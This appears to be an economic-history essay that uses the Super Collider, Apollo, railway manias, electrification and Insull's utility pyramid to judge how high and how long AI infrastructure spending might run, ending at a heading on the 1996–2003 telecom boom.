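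The Superconducting Super Collider is the standard example of outright cancellation. It was to be the world's most powerful particle accelerator, built in an 87-kilometre circular tunnel south of Dallas, Texas. When President Reagan approved it in 1987, the estimated cost was $4.4 billion in 1988 prices. The estimate rose to $5.9 billion in 1989, to about $8.25 billion in 1991 after engineers had redesigned the magnets, and to more than $10 billion by 1993. Part of the early increase came from adding expected inflation, and part of the last increase came from the Clinton administration's plan to build more slowly, which lowered the annual cost but raised the total.

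The House of Representatives voted to stop the collider in 1992, but the Senate saved it. In June 1993 the House voted against it again, by 280 to 150, and the Senate again supported it. In October the House insisted on ending it, by 282 to 143, and Congress cancelled the project. By then the government had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel.

The collider's appropriation for fiscal 1993 was about half a billion dollars, less than 0.01 percent of GDP. Apollo had taken at least fifty times that share, so a general ceiling on spending for science projects cannot explain the collider's cancellation. The Cold War had ended, Congress was worried about the deficit, and most of the foreign partners who were supposed to share the cost had not joined. Congress also did not simply cut the most expensive projects. The day before the June vote on the collider, the House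 had saved the planned space station by one vote, although the station cost several times as much per year.

Sharing the cost among countries makes a project harder to cancel, but it also slows the work and keeps annual spending low. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has seven members. The European Union pays about 45 percent of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay about 9 percent each, mostly by building parts. When the members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected to switch the machine on in 2016 after spending about €5 billion. In 2024 ITER's managers proposed a schedule in which research would start in 2034, and the cost is now several times the original figure. For fiscal 2008 Congress supplied only about $11 million of the $160 million that the American share required, but the project continued.

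### The case for a low ceiling

People who use these projects to set a limit on AI spending rarely spell out the argument. It goes something like this:

1. A project with nothing to sell gets only what politicians give it.
2. Politicians weigh it against other spending, most of which has more voters behind it.
3. They make a large exception only when a rival frightens them, and the exception lasts until the fear fades or the project succeeds.
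4. The Manhattan Project and Apollo were about the largest exceptions that politicians will ever make, and each peaked at roughly half a percent of GDP.

If all four are true, no single science project will get much more than half a percent of GDP for long.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, and the collider and NASA's decline after 1966 both support the second. The third also has decent support. For comparison, Stine's report covers the energy research that the government funded after the oil crises of the 1970s. President Carter called the effort the "moral equivalent of war", but the threat was to people's finances. Funding peaked at 0.1 percent of GDP and fell through the 1980s as oil got cheaper.

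The American return to the Moon is another case. According to The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, NASA's Artemis programme will have spent roughly $105 billion by its first landing, planned for 2028, compared with about $290 billion for Apollo, both in 2025 dollars. The goal is much the same, but the sense of a race is weaker. This is not a clean test, since landing on the Moon should be cheaper the second time, but the lower spending is consistent with the weaker sense of a race.

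The fourth premise is the doubtful one, because it treats two observed peaks as ceilings, and there is little sign that either project was short of money. The Planetary Society concludes that Apollo had the money it needed when it needed it. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what Stine, following the project's historians, calls essentially a "blank check" for the bomb. The Manhattan Project was short of materials and workers. Its pace depended largely on its priority rating in the wartime system for allocating scarce supplies, according to the Manhattan District's *General Priorities Program* (1947), part of the army's official history. A bigger appropriation would not have raised that rating. So 0.4 or 0.5 percent of GDP is better read as what politicians have been willing to pay for one project than as the most they would pay.

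NASA as a whole is better evidence of a ceiling, because it asked for more money and the president refused. It requested $5.58 billion for fiscal 1967, up from the $5.18 billion it had received the year before. Because the economy was growing fast, both sums were 0.69 percent of GDP, so NASA was asking only to keep its share. That puts the ceiling for the American space programme in 1966, with a war in Vietnam to pay for, at a little under 0.7 percent of GDP in new grants. This is only one refusal in one country, and it concerns an entire agency rather than a single project.

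War budgets are a more serious problem for the argument. Federal spending rose from 9.8 percent of GDP in 1940 to 43.6 percent in 1943, when the government borrowed 30 percent of GDP. A rich state can devote a third of its economy to one goal if its leaders think losing would be worse. By 1948 spending had fallen to 11.6 percent.

Even then, the bomb was a minor expense. Brookings puts its cost up to August 1945 at about $20 billion in 1996 dollars, compared with $64 billion for the army's tanks. It seems more likely that the government spent all it could usefully spend on the bomb and had plenty left for tanks than that even a government fighting for survival will not put much into speculative research, though the figures could mean either. In both cases, the low ceiling depends on peace, or at least on politicians not seeing the project as a matter of national survival. A government that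 came to see AI that way would probably fund it as defence, and the United States spent more than 9 percent of GDP on its military in 1968 without being anywhere near full mobilisation.

The interstate highways look like the simplest counterexample. Governments paid for them in peacetime, and Van Nieuwerburgh's and Tunguz's figures for them, between 1.1 and 2.0 percent of GDP, are far above Apollo's.

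Those figures cannot be for the interstates alone. In 1964 the federal government spent $4.7 billion, or 0.74 percent of GDP, on all transport, including aviation. Between 1962 and 1973 that share never rose above 0.76 percent. The federal government paid 90 percent of the cost of the interstates, so even if all of its transport spending had gone to them, the total including the states' share would have stayed below 0.85 percent of GDP. The larger figures almost certainly include the ordinary roads that states, counties and cities were building at the same time. At its peak, spending on the interstates was at most about as large as spending on NASA.

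Funding for the highways lasted longer than NASA's. Federal transport spending was still 0.6 percent of GDP in 1973, when NASA's had fallen to a quarter of a percent. The main reason is probably how Congress set up the highway programme. In 1956 it created a trust fund for highways and put the federal tax on motor fuel into it, so the more people drove, the more money there was for roads. Every state got some of the construction, and drivers could use each stretch as soon as it opened. Because drivers were close to being paying customers, the programme did not have to justify its funding afresh every year. The low ceiling on spending therefore seems to come more from a lack of income than from public ownership. A government AI programme that charged for its services, or had a tax of its own, might not be subject to it.

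## Railways in Britain and the United States

Unlike NASA, railway builders had paying customers, so they could raise money from private investors. In Britain in the 1840s, private individuals provided nearly all the money. In the United States after the Civil War, most of it came from bondholders, many of them in Europe, and the federal government added land and some loans. Investors in both countries paid for far more track than the early traffic could support, and many lost heavily.

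### The British mania

Britain's first modern passenger railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830 and was soon paying its shareholders 9 or 10 percent a year. Others rushed to copy it in the middle of the decade. The speculation collapsed in 1837, the new lines cost about 50 percent more than planned, and shareholders wrote to the railway papers to ask whether railways could be profitable at all. By 1844 dividends had generally risen, and the lines looked successful. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls the episode a wildly speculative mania that was nevertheless profitable for investors. Unfortunately, investors also concluded from it that the sceptics had been wrong.

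The next boom began in late 1843, after a good harvest. Government bonds yielded about 3 percent, and investors hoped for 10 percent from railways. Promoters advertised a new line in the newspapers and invited people to apply for shares. As Campbell and Turner (2012) explain in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, a successful applicant paid a deposit of only 10 percent and promised to pay the rest when the company called for it. The promoters then asked Parliament for an act, which they needed to force landowners to sell. If Parliament agreed, the company called in the remaining money in instalments over the years of construction.

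Small deposits let people commit money they did not have. Someone with £50 could buy one fully paid £50 share, or pay the deposits on ten shares and owe another £450. If the value of a full share then rose by £5, the first buyer gained 10 percent and the second doubled their money. *Deriving the railway mania* (Campbell 2013) argues that this arrangement amplified the boom by letting investors finance many schemes at once, and that later calls for the unpaid balance pushed share prices down.

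Promoters launched 1,263 railway projects in 1845, by one estimate in *The Times*. Parliament passed 263 railway acts the following year. The acts passed from 1844 to 1847 covered roughly 9,500 miles of line, a total that popular histories often attribute to 1846 alone. The table shows each year's railway investment as a share of that year's GDP, using figures from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010).

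| Year | Miles authorised | Miles open | Railway investment (£ million) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 2,044 | 4.8 | 1.0% |
| 1844 | 805 | 2,148 | 5.0 | 1.0% |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,441 | 13.1 | 2.4% |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,036 | 30.0 | 5.2% |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | 43.9 | 7.3% |
| 1848 | 371 | 5,345 | 33.1 | 5.7% |
| 1849 | – | 6,032 | 24.8 | 4.2% |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | 13.1 | 2.5% |

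Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, report slightly different estimates of 5.7 percent for 1846, 6.7 percent for 1847 and 4.7 percent for 1848. In both sets of estimates, the British peak was higher than the roughly 6 percent that American railroads reached around 1870. At the height of the mania, private investors put more than twice as much into railways as Britain spent on its military.

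Share prices peaked in the summer of 1845, two years before spending did. They then fell for four years, with the best-known index down 64 percent by October 1849. Construction continued partly because shareholders had promised to pay further instalments on their shares when companies called for them. Odlyzko adds that they had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it and getting nothing. Even in 1850, with share prices near their lowest, companies spent more than in any year before the mania, so the crash of 1845 did not mean that building was about to stop.

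Companies did not build all the lines Parliament approved. Between 1843 and 1852 the network grew by about 5,300 miles, equal to 54 percent of the 9,800 miles authorised from 1844 to 1848. Odlyzko puts the share at about 60 percent, but he seems to include the 2,000 miles that were open before the mania began. Builders finished some of the remaining lines later, and the usual estimate is that about a third of the authorised lines were never built.

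### What ended the British boom

Critics at the time worried mainly, and reasonably, that Britain would run out of savings. In July 1845 *The Times* asked, "Whence is to come all the money". Promoters promised to build at about £20,000 a mile, so 9,800 miles would have cost nearly £200 million, a third of a year's GDP. In 1847 half of all British investment went into railways.

But investment outside railways also grew, from £25 million in 1844 to £44 million in 1847. Railways were not simply taking money from the rest of the economy. The country as a whole had not exhausted its savings, but many individual investors had. The history website *Railway Mania* reports that they struggled to make the required payments, and that many schemes failed as a result.

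Credit also tightened. In October and November 1845, after a poor harvest and the arrival of potato blight, the Bank of England raised its interest rate from 2.5 to 3.5 percent. Railway shares fell sharply in the same weeks. A financial crisis followed in 1847. Morgan and Narron (2015), in *Crisis Chronicles*, trace it to a massive harvest failure, which forced Britain to import food and drained the Bank's gold. Odlyzko judges that this crisis had little effect on railway investment. His figures show that investment fell by a quarter in 1848, so the crisis probably had some effect, although most of the building went ahead.

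The lasting problem was that the new lines earned too little. Construction cost about 50 percent more than planned, revenue was 30 to 40 percent lower, and running the trains took half of the revenue instead of the expected 40 percent. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, gives the average promise as £2,000 of yearly revenue for each mile. The return on a mile of railway is its revenue, minus running costs, divided by what it cost to build:

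- promised: £2,000 × 60 percent ÷ £20,000 = 6 percent a year
- typical result: £1,300 × 50 percent ÷ £30,000 ≈ 2.2 percent a year

Any one of these errors alone would have left investors with a return of about 4 percent or more, but together they pushed it below the 3 percent that government bonds paid with almost no risk.

Some lines did much worse. The promoters of the East Anglian Railway expected to build it for £8,786 a mile but spent £18,342. In 1855, after years of service, its revenue per mile was still more than a third below the forecast. A committee of inquiry into the York and North Midland found that the railway's lines from before the mania were yielding 7 percent, while those authorised by Parliament in 1845 were yielding 0.6 percent and those from 1846 less than 0.1 percent.

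George Hudson, the chairman who had controlled the York and North Midland, was known as the Railway King. In 1849 shareholders learned that he had falsified accounts and stolen from his companies, and many people blamed him for their losses. Odlyzko argues that fraud hid the poor returns for a while but did not cause them, since profits also plummeted at honest, well-run railways.

The new lines also took traffic from the old ones. Campbell and Turner used railway timetables to work out, for each stretch of track, whether passengers could have travelled another way. In 1843, 72 percent of routes had no competing line. By 1850, only 32 percent of the established companies' routes had none. Much of the new track also ran through districts with fewer people.

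Established companies built many of these lines. Campbell and Turner compare their position to a prisoner's dilemma. The companies might all have done best if none had expanded, but any company that held back risked a rival building the line and taking its passengers. Campbell and Turner reconstructed what would have happened if individual companies had not expanded, and found that they would have faced even more competition than they did.

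Dividends across the industry reached 7.0 percent of the shares' face value in 1847 and fell to 2.7 percent by the end of 1850. By then few people wanted to fund another railway. Tighter credit and unpaid calls on shares had slowed the boom, but poor revenue best explains why investors did not return when credit eased.

### Were the investors irrational?

British railway investors set out to enlarge a network of 2,000 miles at least tenfold in about six years. Odlyzko argues that by the middle of 1846 they had enough public information to see that railways as a whole could not earn the returns they hoped for. In October 1846 the science writer Dionysius Lardner explained the main reason for this in a widely read survey, but investors carried on. In an efficient market, people who expected a fall would have bet against the shares and brought prices down quickly, but prices took four years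 to reach the bottom.

Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, argues that investors were short-sighted but rational. He compared the shares of established railways with those of 22 large companies in other industries, including banks, canals and docks, in each of 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850. Railway shares looked overpriced in 80 of those weeks if he ignored future dividend growth. When he allowed for actual growth over the next two years, the overpricing disappeared during the boom. When he allowed for six years of growth, the shares looked overpriced in 41 weeks. Investors had apparently forecast dividends well for the next couple of years but badly after that.

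Campbell and Odlyzko both accept that investors misjudged the railways' long-run prospects, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Campbell finds the mistake understandable because most railways had been paying dividends for only a few years, and it was hard to predict the failed harvests or how many new lines Parliament would allow. Odlyzko thinks a little sceptical arithmetic would have exposed the mistake.

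Campbell's main test covers only established companies that paid dividends. For the hundreds of new ones, he could only compare share prices with the money that shareholders had paid in or still owed, which he calls a basic approximation. Even a share price that correctly reflects the next two years is a poor reason to build a railway that has to earn money for decades. Campbell may well be right about the price of existing railways, but Odlyzko has the better case about the decision to build so many more.

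Campbell and Turner checked lists of subscribers printed by Parliament and found little support for the popular explanation that gullible amateurs supplied the money. Women and clergymen, stereotypically the naive investors, pledged 1.2 percent of the capital, while merchants pledged 31 percent. Railway directors and promoters also invested, and did no better than other experienced investors.

These lists make the investors look somewhat richer and more expert than they were. The 1846 list names only people who pledged at least £2,000, so it leaves out small investors at the height of the boom, and subscribers could sell their shares to others. Still, much of the money clearly came from people with solid business experience, which did not stop them from overbuilding.

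### American railroads and borrowed money

American stock markets were small, so railroads borrowed instead of selling shares. Ahamed estimates that bonds paid for more than three-quarters of railroad construction in the boom of the 1870s. This made the companies fragile, because a railroad could cut its dividend when earnings fell, but it would default if it missed an interest payment.

The federal government also granted roughly 130 million acres of public land for railroads between 1850 and 1871, in alternate squares along their routes. It lent about $65 million in government bonds to the companies that built the first transcontinental line and its branches, and eventually recovered most of the money. American railroads were therefore partly a government project. A company usually had to build track before it received its land, and the land was worth little until settlers arrived. The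 grants gave railroads a reason to build ahead of demand, mostly with outside money.

Between 1865 and 1872 the American network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles. Spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, which Ahamed puts at nearly 5 percent of GDP, a little below the peak in Ulmer's data. Companies had laid duplicate lines, and much of the new track ran through thinly populated parts of the Midwest. Revenue was disappointing, and by the autumn of 1872, a year before the panic, barely 100 of the country's 350 railroad companies were paying dividends.

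The most ambitious project was the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to Puget Sound on the Pacific coast. It had a huge land grant but no federal loan. The banker Jay Cooke, who had sold $2 billion of government bonds to the public during the Civil War, agreed to raise $100 million for it. Ahamed compares this to more than $1 trillion today, relative to the size of the world economy. That looks too high, because on his own figures the sum was about 1.2 percent of American GDP, which would now be roughly $400 billion.

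Cooke needed European buyers for his bonds, but war between France and Prussia had unsettled European markets in 1870, and political scandals were giving American railroads a bad name. The Rothschilds, who ran the largest bank in the world, would accept American railroad bonds only with a US government guarantee. By the beginning of 1873 Cooke had raised just $14 million, and the company had laid less than a third of its track. He began lending it money from his own bank, whose depositors could withdraw their money at any time.

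On September 18, 1873, the big New York banks stopped lending to Cooke, and his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange shut for ten days. By November, 55 railroads had failed, and another 60 went bankrupt by the following September. Within two years, a third of all American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest. Builders laid about 7,500 miles of track in 1872 and 1,600 in 1875.

Tighter credit set off the panic of 1873, but the panic did so much damage because railroad revenue was weak. If most railroads had earned enough to pay their interest, Cooke's failure would have delayed new lines without bankrupting so many existing ones.

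Building picked up again in 1879. Companies laid about 11,600 miles of track in 1882 and, after another slump, nearly 13,000 miles in 1887, the most in any year of American history. Ahamed calls the later waves "mini-booms" and dates them to 1881 and 1893, but they added more track than the boom before 1873, and by 1893 construction had already fallen well below its peak.

The panic of 1893 resembled the earlier one. Railroads had again built competing lines, and freight rates had been falling for years while the interest on railroad bonds had not. European investors had been selling American securities since 1890, when the London bank Barings nearly collapsed, and they feared that the United States would stop exchanging dollars for gold. The Philadelphia and Reading Railroad failed in February 1893. The Northern Pacific, which other owners had finished after Cooke, failed later that year,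 as did the Union Pacific and the Santa Fe. By the middle of 1894 about a quarter of the country's railroad mileage belonged to bankrupt companies, and in 1895 builders laid fewer than 2,000 miles.

### Who lost and who kept the track

When an American railroad defaulted, a court usually appointed a receiver to run it. The trains kept running while the company and its creditors argued over who would take the loss. Bondholders often had to accept new securities that paid less or promised no fixed payments, and shareholders sometimes lost everything. The railroad then had less interest to pay and could try to raise money again.

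The Northern Pacific went bankrupt twice. In 1875 its bondholders exchanged their bonds for preferred shares, which paid a dividend only if the company could afford one. With its old debt gone, the company borrowed again and completed its line to the Pacific in 1883, ten years after Cooke's bank closed. It went bankrupt again in 1893, and a new company took over its track and trains in 1896.

In Britain the losses fell mainly on ordinary shareholders. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in Hudson's York and North Midland that were originally priced at £50, had once reached £120, and were worth £20 by the end of 1849. Lenders and holders of preference shares, which had a prior claim on profits, usually did very well. So did the shareholders of small lines that a larger company had bought or leased on generous terms. The larger company's shareholders had to make up the difference if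 the line earned less than expected.

American railroad companies repeatedly cut workers' wages after 1873, and in 1877 the cuts provoked a strike that spread across much of the country.

The British public benefited from the railways, as passenger numbers almost tripled during the 1840s and competition brought fares down. In 1855 *The Economist* praised the railways as feats of engineering but wrote that "commercially, they are great failures". By 1870 dividends had still not come close to their earlier heights.

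### Why building resumed

Travellers and farmers still wanted railways after each bust. Towns without a station kept asking for one, and celebrated with parades and fireworks when they got a line. In the United States, settlers were still moving west, steel rails were getting cheaper, and the return to the gold standard in 1879 made foreign lenders less worried about being repaid in depreciated dollars. American companies had about 70,000 miles of track when the panic of 1873 began. They had more than 160,000 by 1890, and the network peaked at about 254,000 miles in 1916. More than two-thirds of that peak mileage was added after the 1873 crash, which had seemed to end the boom.

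British building resumed at a slower pace. From 1851 to 1860 companies invested between 1.2 and 1.9 percent of GDP in railways every year, and the network grew from 6,600 to 10,400 miles. That share was about a fifth of the 1847 peak, but more than the country had spent just before the mania. Because companies sustained this spending for a decade, the 1850s are a better guide to the spending ceiling than 1847.

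### Ahamed's comparison with AI

Ahamed thinks the boom of the early 1870s may be the most instructive parallel to AI. In June 2026, he cited projections that the leading technology companies and AI start-ups would together spend $800 billion to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure for the next few years. Their managers face much the same choice as British railway directors did. They may know that the industry is building too much, but each believes that the winners will earn enormous rewards, so none wants to slow down.

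Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, the main builders of AI, are profitable enough to pay for much of their construction from earnings, whereas the Northern Pacific had to sell bonds before it had much of a railway. Ahamed acknowledges that these profits reassured investors until recently, but gives two reasons why they no longer should. First, spending plans have kept growing, so even these companies are turning to bonds, private credit funds and separate financing vehicles. Second, a war in the Middle East has raised long-term interest rates and may reduce investment from the region, much as the war of 1870 cut off Cooke's European buyers. Ahamed thinks an AI start-up could run out of money or Oracle could have to scale back drastically, and that either event might frighten investors as Cooke's failure did.

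The reply is convincing about bankruptcies. A company with large profits from other businesses can stop building data centres and still pay its debts, so a wave of failures among the biggest builders, like the one after 1873, seems unlikely. The reply is less convincing about spending, because a profitable company can also cut its construction budget, and may do so sooner than a railway company with a half-finished line to complete.

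Britain in the 1840s is a better test of the reply than America in the 1870s. The established British railways were profitable when they began to expand, and their dividends were still rising in 1847. Most of their lines survived, often as part of larger companies, but the companies' shares lost more than half their value. The comparison is imperfect because these companies raised construction money from shareholders and lenders, while the largest AI builders have paid for much of their construction out of earnings. Profits probably help a company survive a boom, but they did not protect British shareholders from the cost of building too much.

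Ahamed estimates that the panic of 1873 set back the American railroad network by about half a decade. He expects AI investment to continue for decades even if a crash causes a similar setback.

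## Electrification

Electrification fits the pattern of an infrastructure boom least well. As with the railways, private investors paid for an expensive new network, often ahead of demand. But the network took about fifty years to build, and spending on it never came close to the railways' share of GDP. The industry's great financial collapse in 1932 did surprisingly little harm to the business of selling electricity.

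### From city blocks to whole regions

Thomas Edison's company opened the first American central power station on Pearl Street in New York in 1882. A central station sells electricity to many customers, but most early users of electric light bought generators for their own basements. Edison's direct current lost so much energy in the wires that a station could serve only customers within about a mile. In the 1890s engineers learned to send alternating current over long distances at high voltage and convert it near the customer, so one large station could replace many small ones.

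Electric utilities spent their capital on generators, buildings, substations and wires, most of which they had to buy before they could sell any electricity. *Personal and Financial Networks in the US Electric Utility Industry* (Hausman, 2004) reports that before the First World War, only the early railways had needed as much capital per dollar of output. Utilities could not finance their growth from their own profits, and outside investors thought them risky. Equipment manufacturers sometimes accepted a new utility's shares and bonds as payment.

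Ulmer's *Capital in Transportation, Communications, and Public Utilities* (1960) estimated yearly investment by railroads and by private electric utilities. The table lists the utilities' investment alongside their generating capacity at the end of each year (the end of June for 1902).

| Year | Capacity (million kilowatts) | Investment that year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1902 | 1.2 | 82 |
| 1907 | 2.8 | 125 |
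| 1912 | 5.3 | 259 |
| 1917 | 9.4 | 284 |
| 1922 | 14.6 | 384 |
| 1927 | 24.4 | 683 |
| 1932 | 32.6 | 234 |

Capacity doubled about every six years. The annual investment figures before 1919 are rough because Ulmer had to spread five-year totals across single years. The later figures are better, and they show that investment was unusually steady for a boom. Utilities spent between $650 million and $790 million every year from 1923 to 1930.

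Investment from 1905 to 1925 totaled about $5.7 billion, or roughly 0.5 percent of GDP over those years, which matches the lower of Van Nieuwerburgh's two estimates. The share peaked at about 0.9 percent in 1924. These figures leave out city-owned utilities, factories' own generators and electric streetcars. Street railways had more than twice as much capital as electric utilities in the first decade of the century, so a broad definition of electrification would give a noticeably higher share.

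### Keeping the plant busy

A power station costs almost as much to own when it is idle as when it is running. Samuel Insull, Edison's former secretary, built his career on this fact. In 1892 he took over Chicago Edison, one of about thirty central station companies in the city. He learned to separate operating costs, mainly fuel, from fixed costs, which depended on the highest demand the station had to meet.

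Suppose a power station has fixed costs of $1,200 a day and can produce 10,000 kilowatt-hours an hour. If it sells its full output for only four hours each evening, for lighting, each kilowatt-hour has to cover 3 cents of fixed costs. If it also sells its full output to streetcar companies for eight hours during the day, this falls to 1 cent.

Insull therefore looked for customers who used electricity at different times, a practice known as load-building, and offered them very low prices. In 1902 he agreed to supply one of Chicago's elevated railways. At the time, the city's street and elevated railways used three times as much power as all of Chicago Edison's customers. *From Insull to Enron* (Cudahy and Henderson, 2005) reports that the railway contracts made it easy to find investors for further expansion, and that Insull's price fell from 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1892 to 2.5 cents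 in 1909.

Even so, much of the industry's equipment stood idle much of the time. In the average state between 1902 and 1937, private utilities produced about 26 percent of what their generators could have produced by running nonstop, according to the data in Lyon and Wilson (2012), *Capture or contract?*

### Monopoly and the cost of borrowing

City politics made lenders nervous. A utility needed a franchise from the city council to run its wires along the streets, and the council could grant another to a rival at any time. In the late 1890s, Chicago politicians tried to get money out of Insull by creating a rival called Commonwealth Electric and giving it a fifty-year franchise. They then discovered that Insull had quietly acquired the exclusive right to buy from every American maker of electrical equipment. Their company couldn't supply electricity without that equipment, and Insull bought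 it for $50,000.

In 1898 Insull told a convention of utility executives that competition "compels corporations to pay a very high price for capital". He proposed giving each area a single utility and having a state commission limit its prices to cost plus a reasonable profit. Few of the executives liked the idea. They came to accept it over the next decade, as the number of city-owned utilities tripled and state regulation began to look like the safer option. According to Lyon and Wilson's dates, 29 states had adopted state regulation by 1915.

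A monopoly with approved prices has steadier revenue than a company that a rival can undercut, so lenders should charge it less. Hausman and Neufeld (2002), in *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation*, used data on individual companies' bonds from 1910 to 1919 and found that state regulation lowered borrowing costs slightly.

It is also unclear whether regulation led to more building. Lyon and Wilson found that utilities invested substantially less after a state took over regulation from its cities. They infer that the utilities had captured the regulators and were using their monopolies to charge more and sell less. The timing makes this hard to test, because many states switched shortly before the First World War, when investment was falling nationally. Ulmer puts national investment at $1.03 billion for 1908 to 1912 and $0.86 billion for the next five years. Still,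 the finding counts against Insull's claim that investors were only waiting for protection.

Local monopoly may have helped investors more by sparing them the duplicate networks that had hurt the railways, since a city with one electric utility needed only one set of wires.

### Insull's pyramid

A holding company owns controlling shares in other companies. Small-town utilities had trouble selling bonds and hiring good engineers, and a holding company could do both for dozens of them. Insull set up his main holding company, Middle West Utilities, in 1912.

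After the war, Insull's companies began selling securities to their own customers with the pitch "if the light shines, you know your money is safe". The number of Illinois residents who owned utility securities rose from 50,000 in 1919 to nearly 500,000 in 1921. By 1923 Insull could joke that his companies might raise money on "a piece of brown paper with a signature on it".

State commissions regulated the utilities but not the holding companies above them. A holding company could borrow to buy control of a utility, and a second holding company could borrow to buy control of the first. By one estimate, Insull controlled at least half a billion dollars of assets with about $27 million of capital.

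A simple example shows the danger of a holding-company pyramid. Suppose a utility earns $100 a year before interest and owes $60 a year in interest and preferred dividends. A holding company owns all the utility's ordinary shares and owes $24 a year of its own. A second holding company owns the first and owes another $10 a year.

| | Normal year | After a 6% fall in earnings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
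| Utility's earnings before interest | $100 | $94 | −6% |
| Left for the first holding company | $40 | $34 | −15% |
| Left for the second holding company | $16 | $10 | −38% |
| Left for the second company's shareholders | $6 | $0 | −100% |

The two companies at the top of Insull's pyramid sat on six layers of other companies. A slightly disappointing year at the bottom could leave shareholders at the top with nothing. In good years, small gains at the bottom became large ones at the top, which helps explain why the shares were so popular. Shares in one of the two, Insull Utility Investments, rose from $30 to $147 in the first eight months of 1929, according to American Heritage.

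Insull had created both companies to keep control of his businesses after Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland financier, began buying up their shares. In 1930 he agreed to buy Eaton out for $56 million. The Chicago banks could not lend him the full amount, so he borrowed $20 million in New York and put up shares from the two companies as collateral. He had also promised President Hoover he would spend $200 million on new construction to help the country through the slump.

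Share prices fell sharply after Britain left the gold standard in September 1931, and by the end of the year Insull had pledged everything the two companies owned. Time's *Shaken Empire (Cont'd)* reported that the pledged shares by then barely covered the companies' bank debts. Both went into receivership in 1932, and so did Middle West, whose subsidiaries served 5,321 towns and villages in 36 states. Until the collapse, Insull's companies had never missed an interest or dividend payment, although they had paid some dividends in new shares instead of cash. Falling share prices seem to have brought the pyramid down before falling income could.

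### The lights stayed on

During the Depression, revenue fell by 63 percent at American manufacturers and by 6 percent at electric utilities. According to Time, the receivers at Middle West had to reorganise the parent without disturbing the profitable operation of its 119 subsidiaries. Cudahy and Henderson cite a later tally that put the public's losses at $638 million, or 24 percent of the Insull securities it had held. Almost all of the losses were in the holding companies and investment trusts. Juries acquitted Insull of fraud and embezzlement. In 1935 Congress passed a law to break up the largest holding companies.

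Private utilities cut their investment in construction by five-sixths, from $769 million in 1930 to $129 million in 1933. Utilities build mainly to meet growth in demand. A utility that expects demand to rise by 10 percent needs about 10 percent more capacity, but if it then expects no growth, it needs only replacements. A small change in expected demand can therefore stop most of its construction. From 1932 to 1936, the utilities spent too little even to offset wear and aging.

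Investment was back to $454 million by 1937, which suggests that demand for power was rising again. But adjusted for construction costs, spending by private utilities did not pass its 1924 level until 1948. The war accounts for some of that delay, and Ulmer's series also excludes the power projects the federal government began building in the 1930s.

### Why the factories took so long

Factories were slow to switch to electricity and even slower to benefit from it. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, measure it with total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that produce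 it. In American manufacturing, this productivity grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, a surge that began 37 years after the Pearl Street power station opened.

A steam-powered factory drove all its machines from one engine through rotating shafts and belts. Owners who adopted electricity usually kept the building and most of the shafts and used motors to turn them, which saved little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which removed the need for shafts and allowed a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order of the work. But this meant replacing the whole factory, which did not pay while the old one still worked. The price utilities charged for electricity also did not fall substantially in real terms until the First World War. Electricity's share of factory power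 rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929.

Higher wages also contributed to the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to reorganise. David and Wright argue that electrification and the change in the labour market reinforced each other. The surge reached thirteen of fourteen major industry groups, which is consistent with a shared cause but doesn't show how much electric motors contributed.

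A delay like this is hard on investors who need the gains early. At 6 percent interest, an unpaid debt of $100 grows to about $574 in thirty years. The equipment may also be retired before the gains arrive. Ulmer's estimates assume that utilities retired 70 percent of the equipment installed before 1898 within twenty years, and all of it within thirty. Someone who financed a power station in 1885, hoping to transform manufacturing, would have seen it scrapped before that happened.

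Utilities survived the wait because they had other sources of revenue. Shops and offices paid for lighting from the start, and revenue from streetcars soon followed.

### A boom below 1 percent

Electrification weakens the claim that infrastructure booms reach several percent of GDP. Private utilities never spent more than about 0.9 percent of GDP on it, although many economists consider it one of the most important technologies in history. Including spending on streetcars and factory generators would raise the figure, but probably not to the level of the railways.

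The peak in electrification spending is poor evidence for a low ceiling on AI spending. In the 1920s investors were offering utilities and their holding companies all the money they asked for. Spending seems to have levelled off because customers could adopt electricity only as fast as they could wire their houses and replace their factories. If customers had been ready sooner, the peak might have been much higher.

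The second half of the claim, that booms end in busts, holds up better. Investment fell by five-sixths and large companies defaulted. But the fall followed eight years of steady spending and came during the worst depression in American history. Even then, the utilities kept nearly all their revenue. Unlike the new lines of the British railway mania, most electric utilities were sound businesses, and the heaviest losses fell on people who had bought shares in them through several layers of debt. Without the Depression, construction might have continued at about $700 million a year for some time, but Insull's pyramid would probably still have failed the next time share prices fell far enough.

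## Telecom and fibre, 1996 to 2003

For most of the twentieth century, American telephone companies had the kind of protected local monopoly that Insull wanted for electricity. Congress ended that protection with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Over the next four years telecom companies more than doubled their yearly spending on networks, but by 2003 they had cut it almost back to where it started. They left behind far more long-distance fibre than anyone needed, partly because engineers kept finding ways to send more data through existing fibre.

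### Open markets and borrowed money

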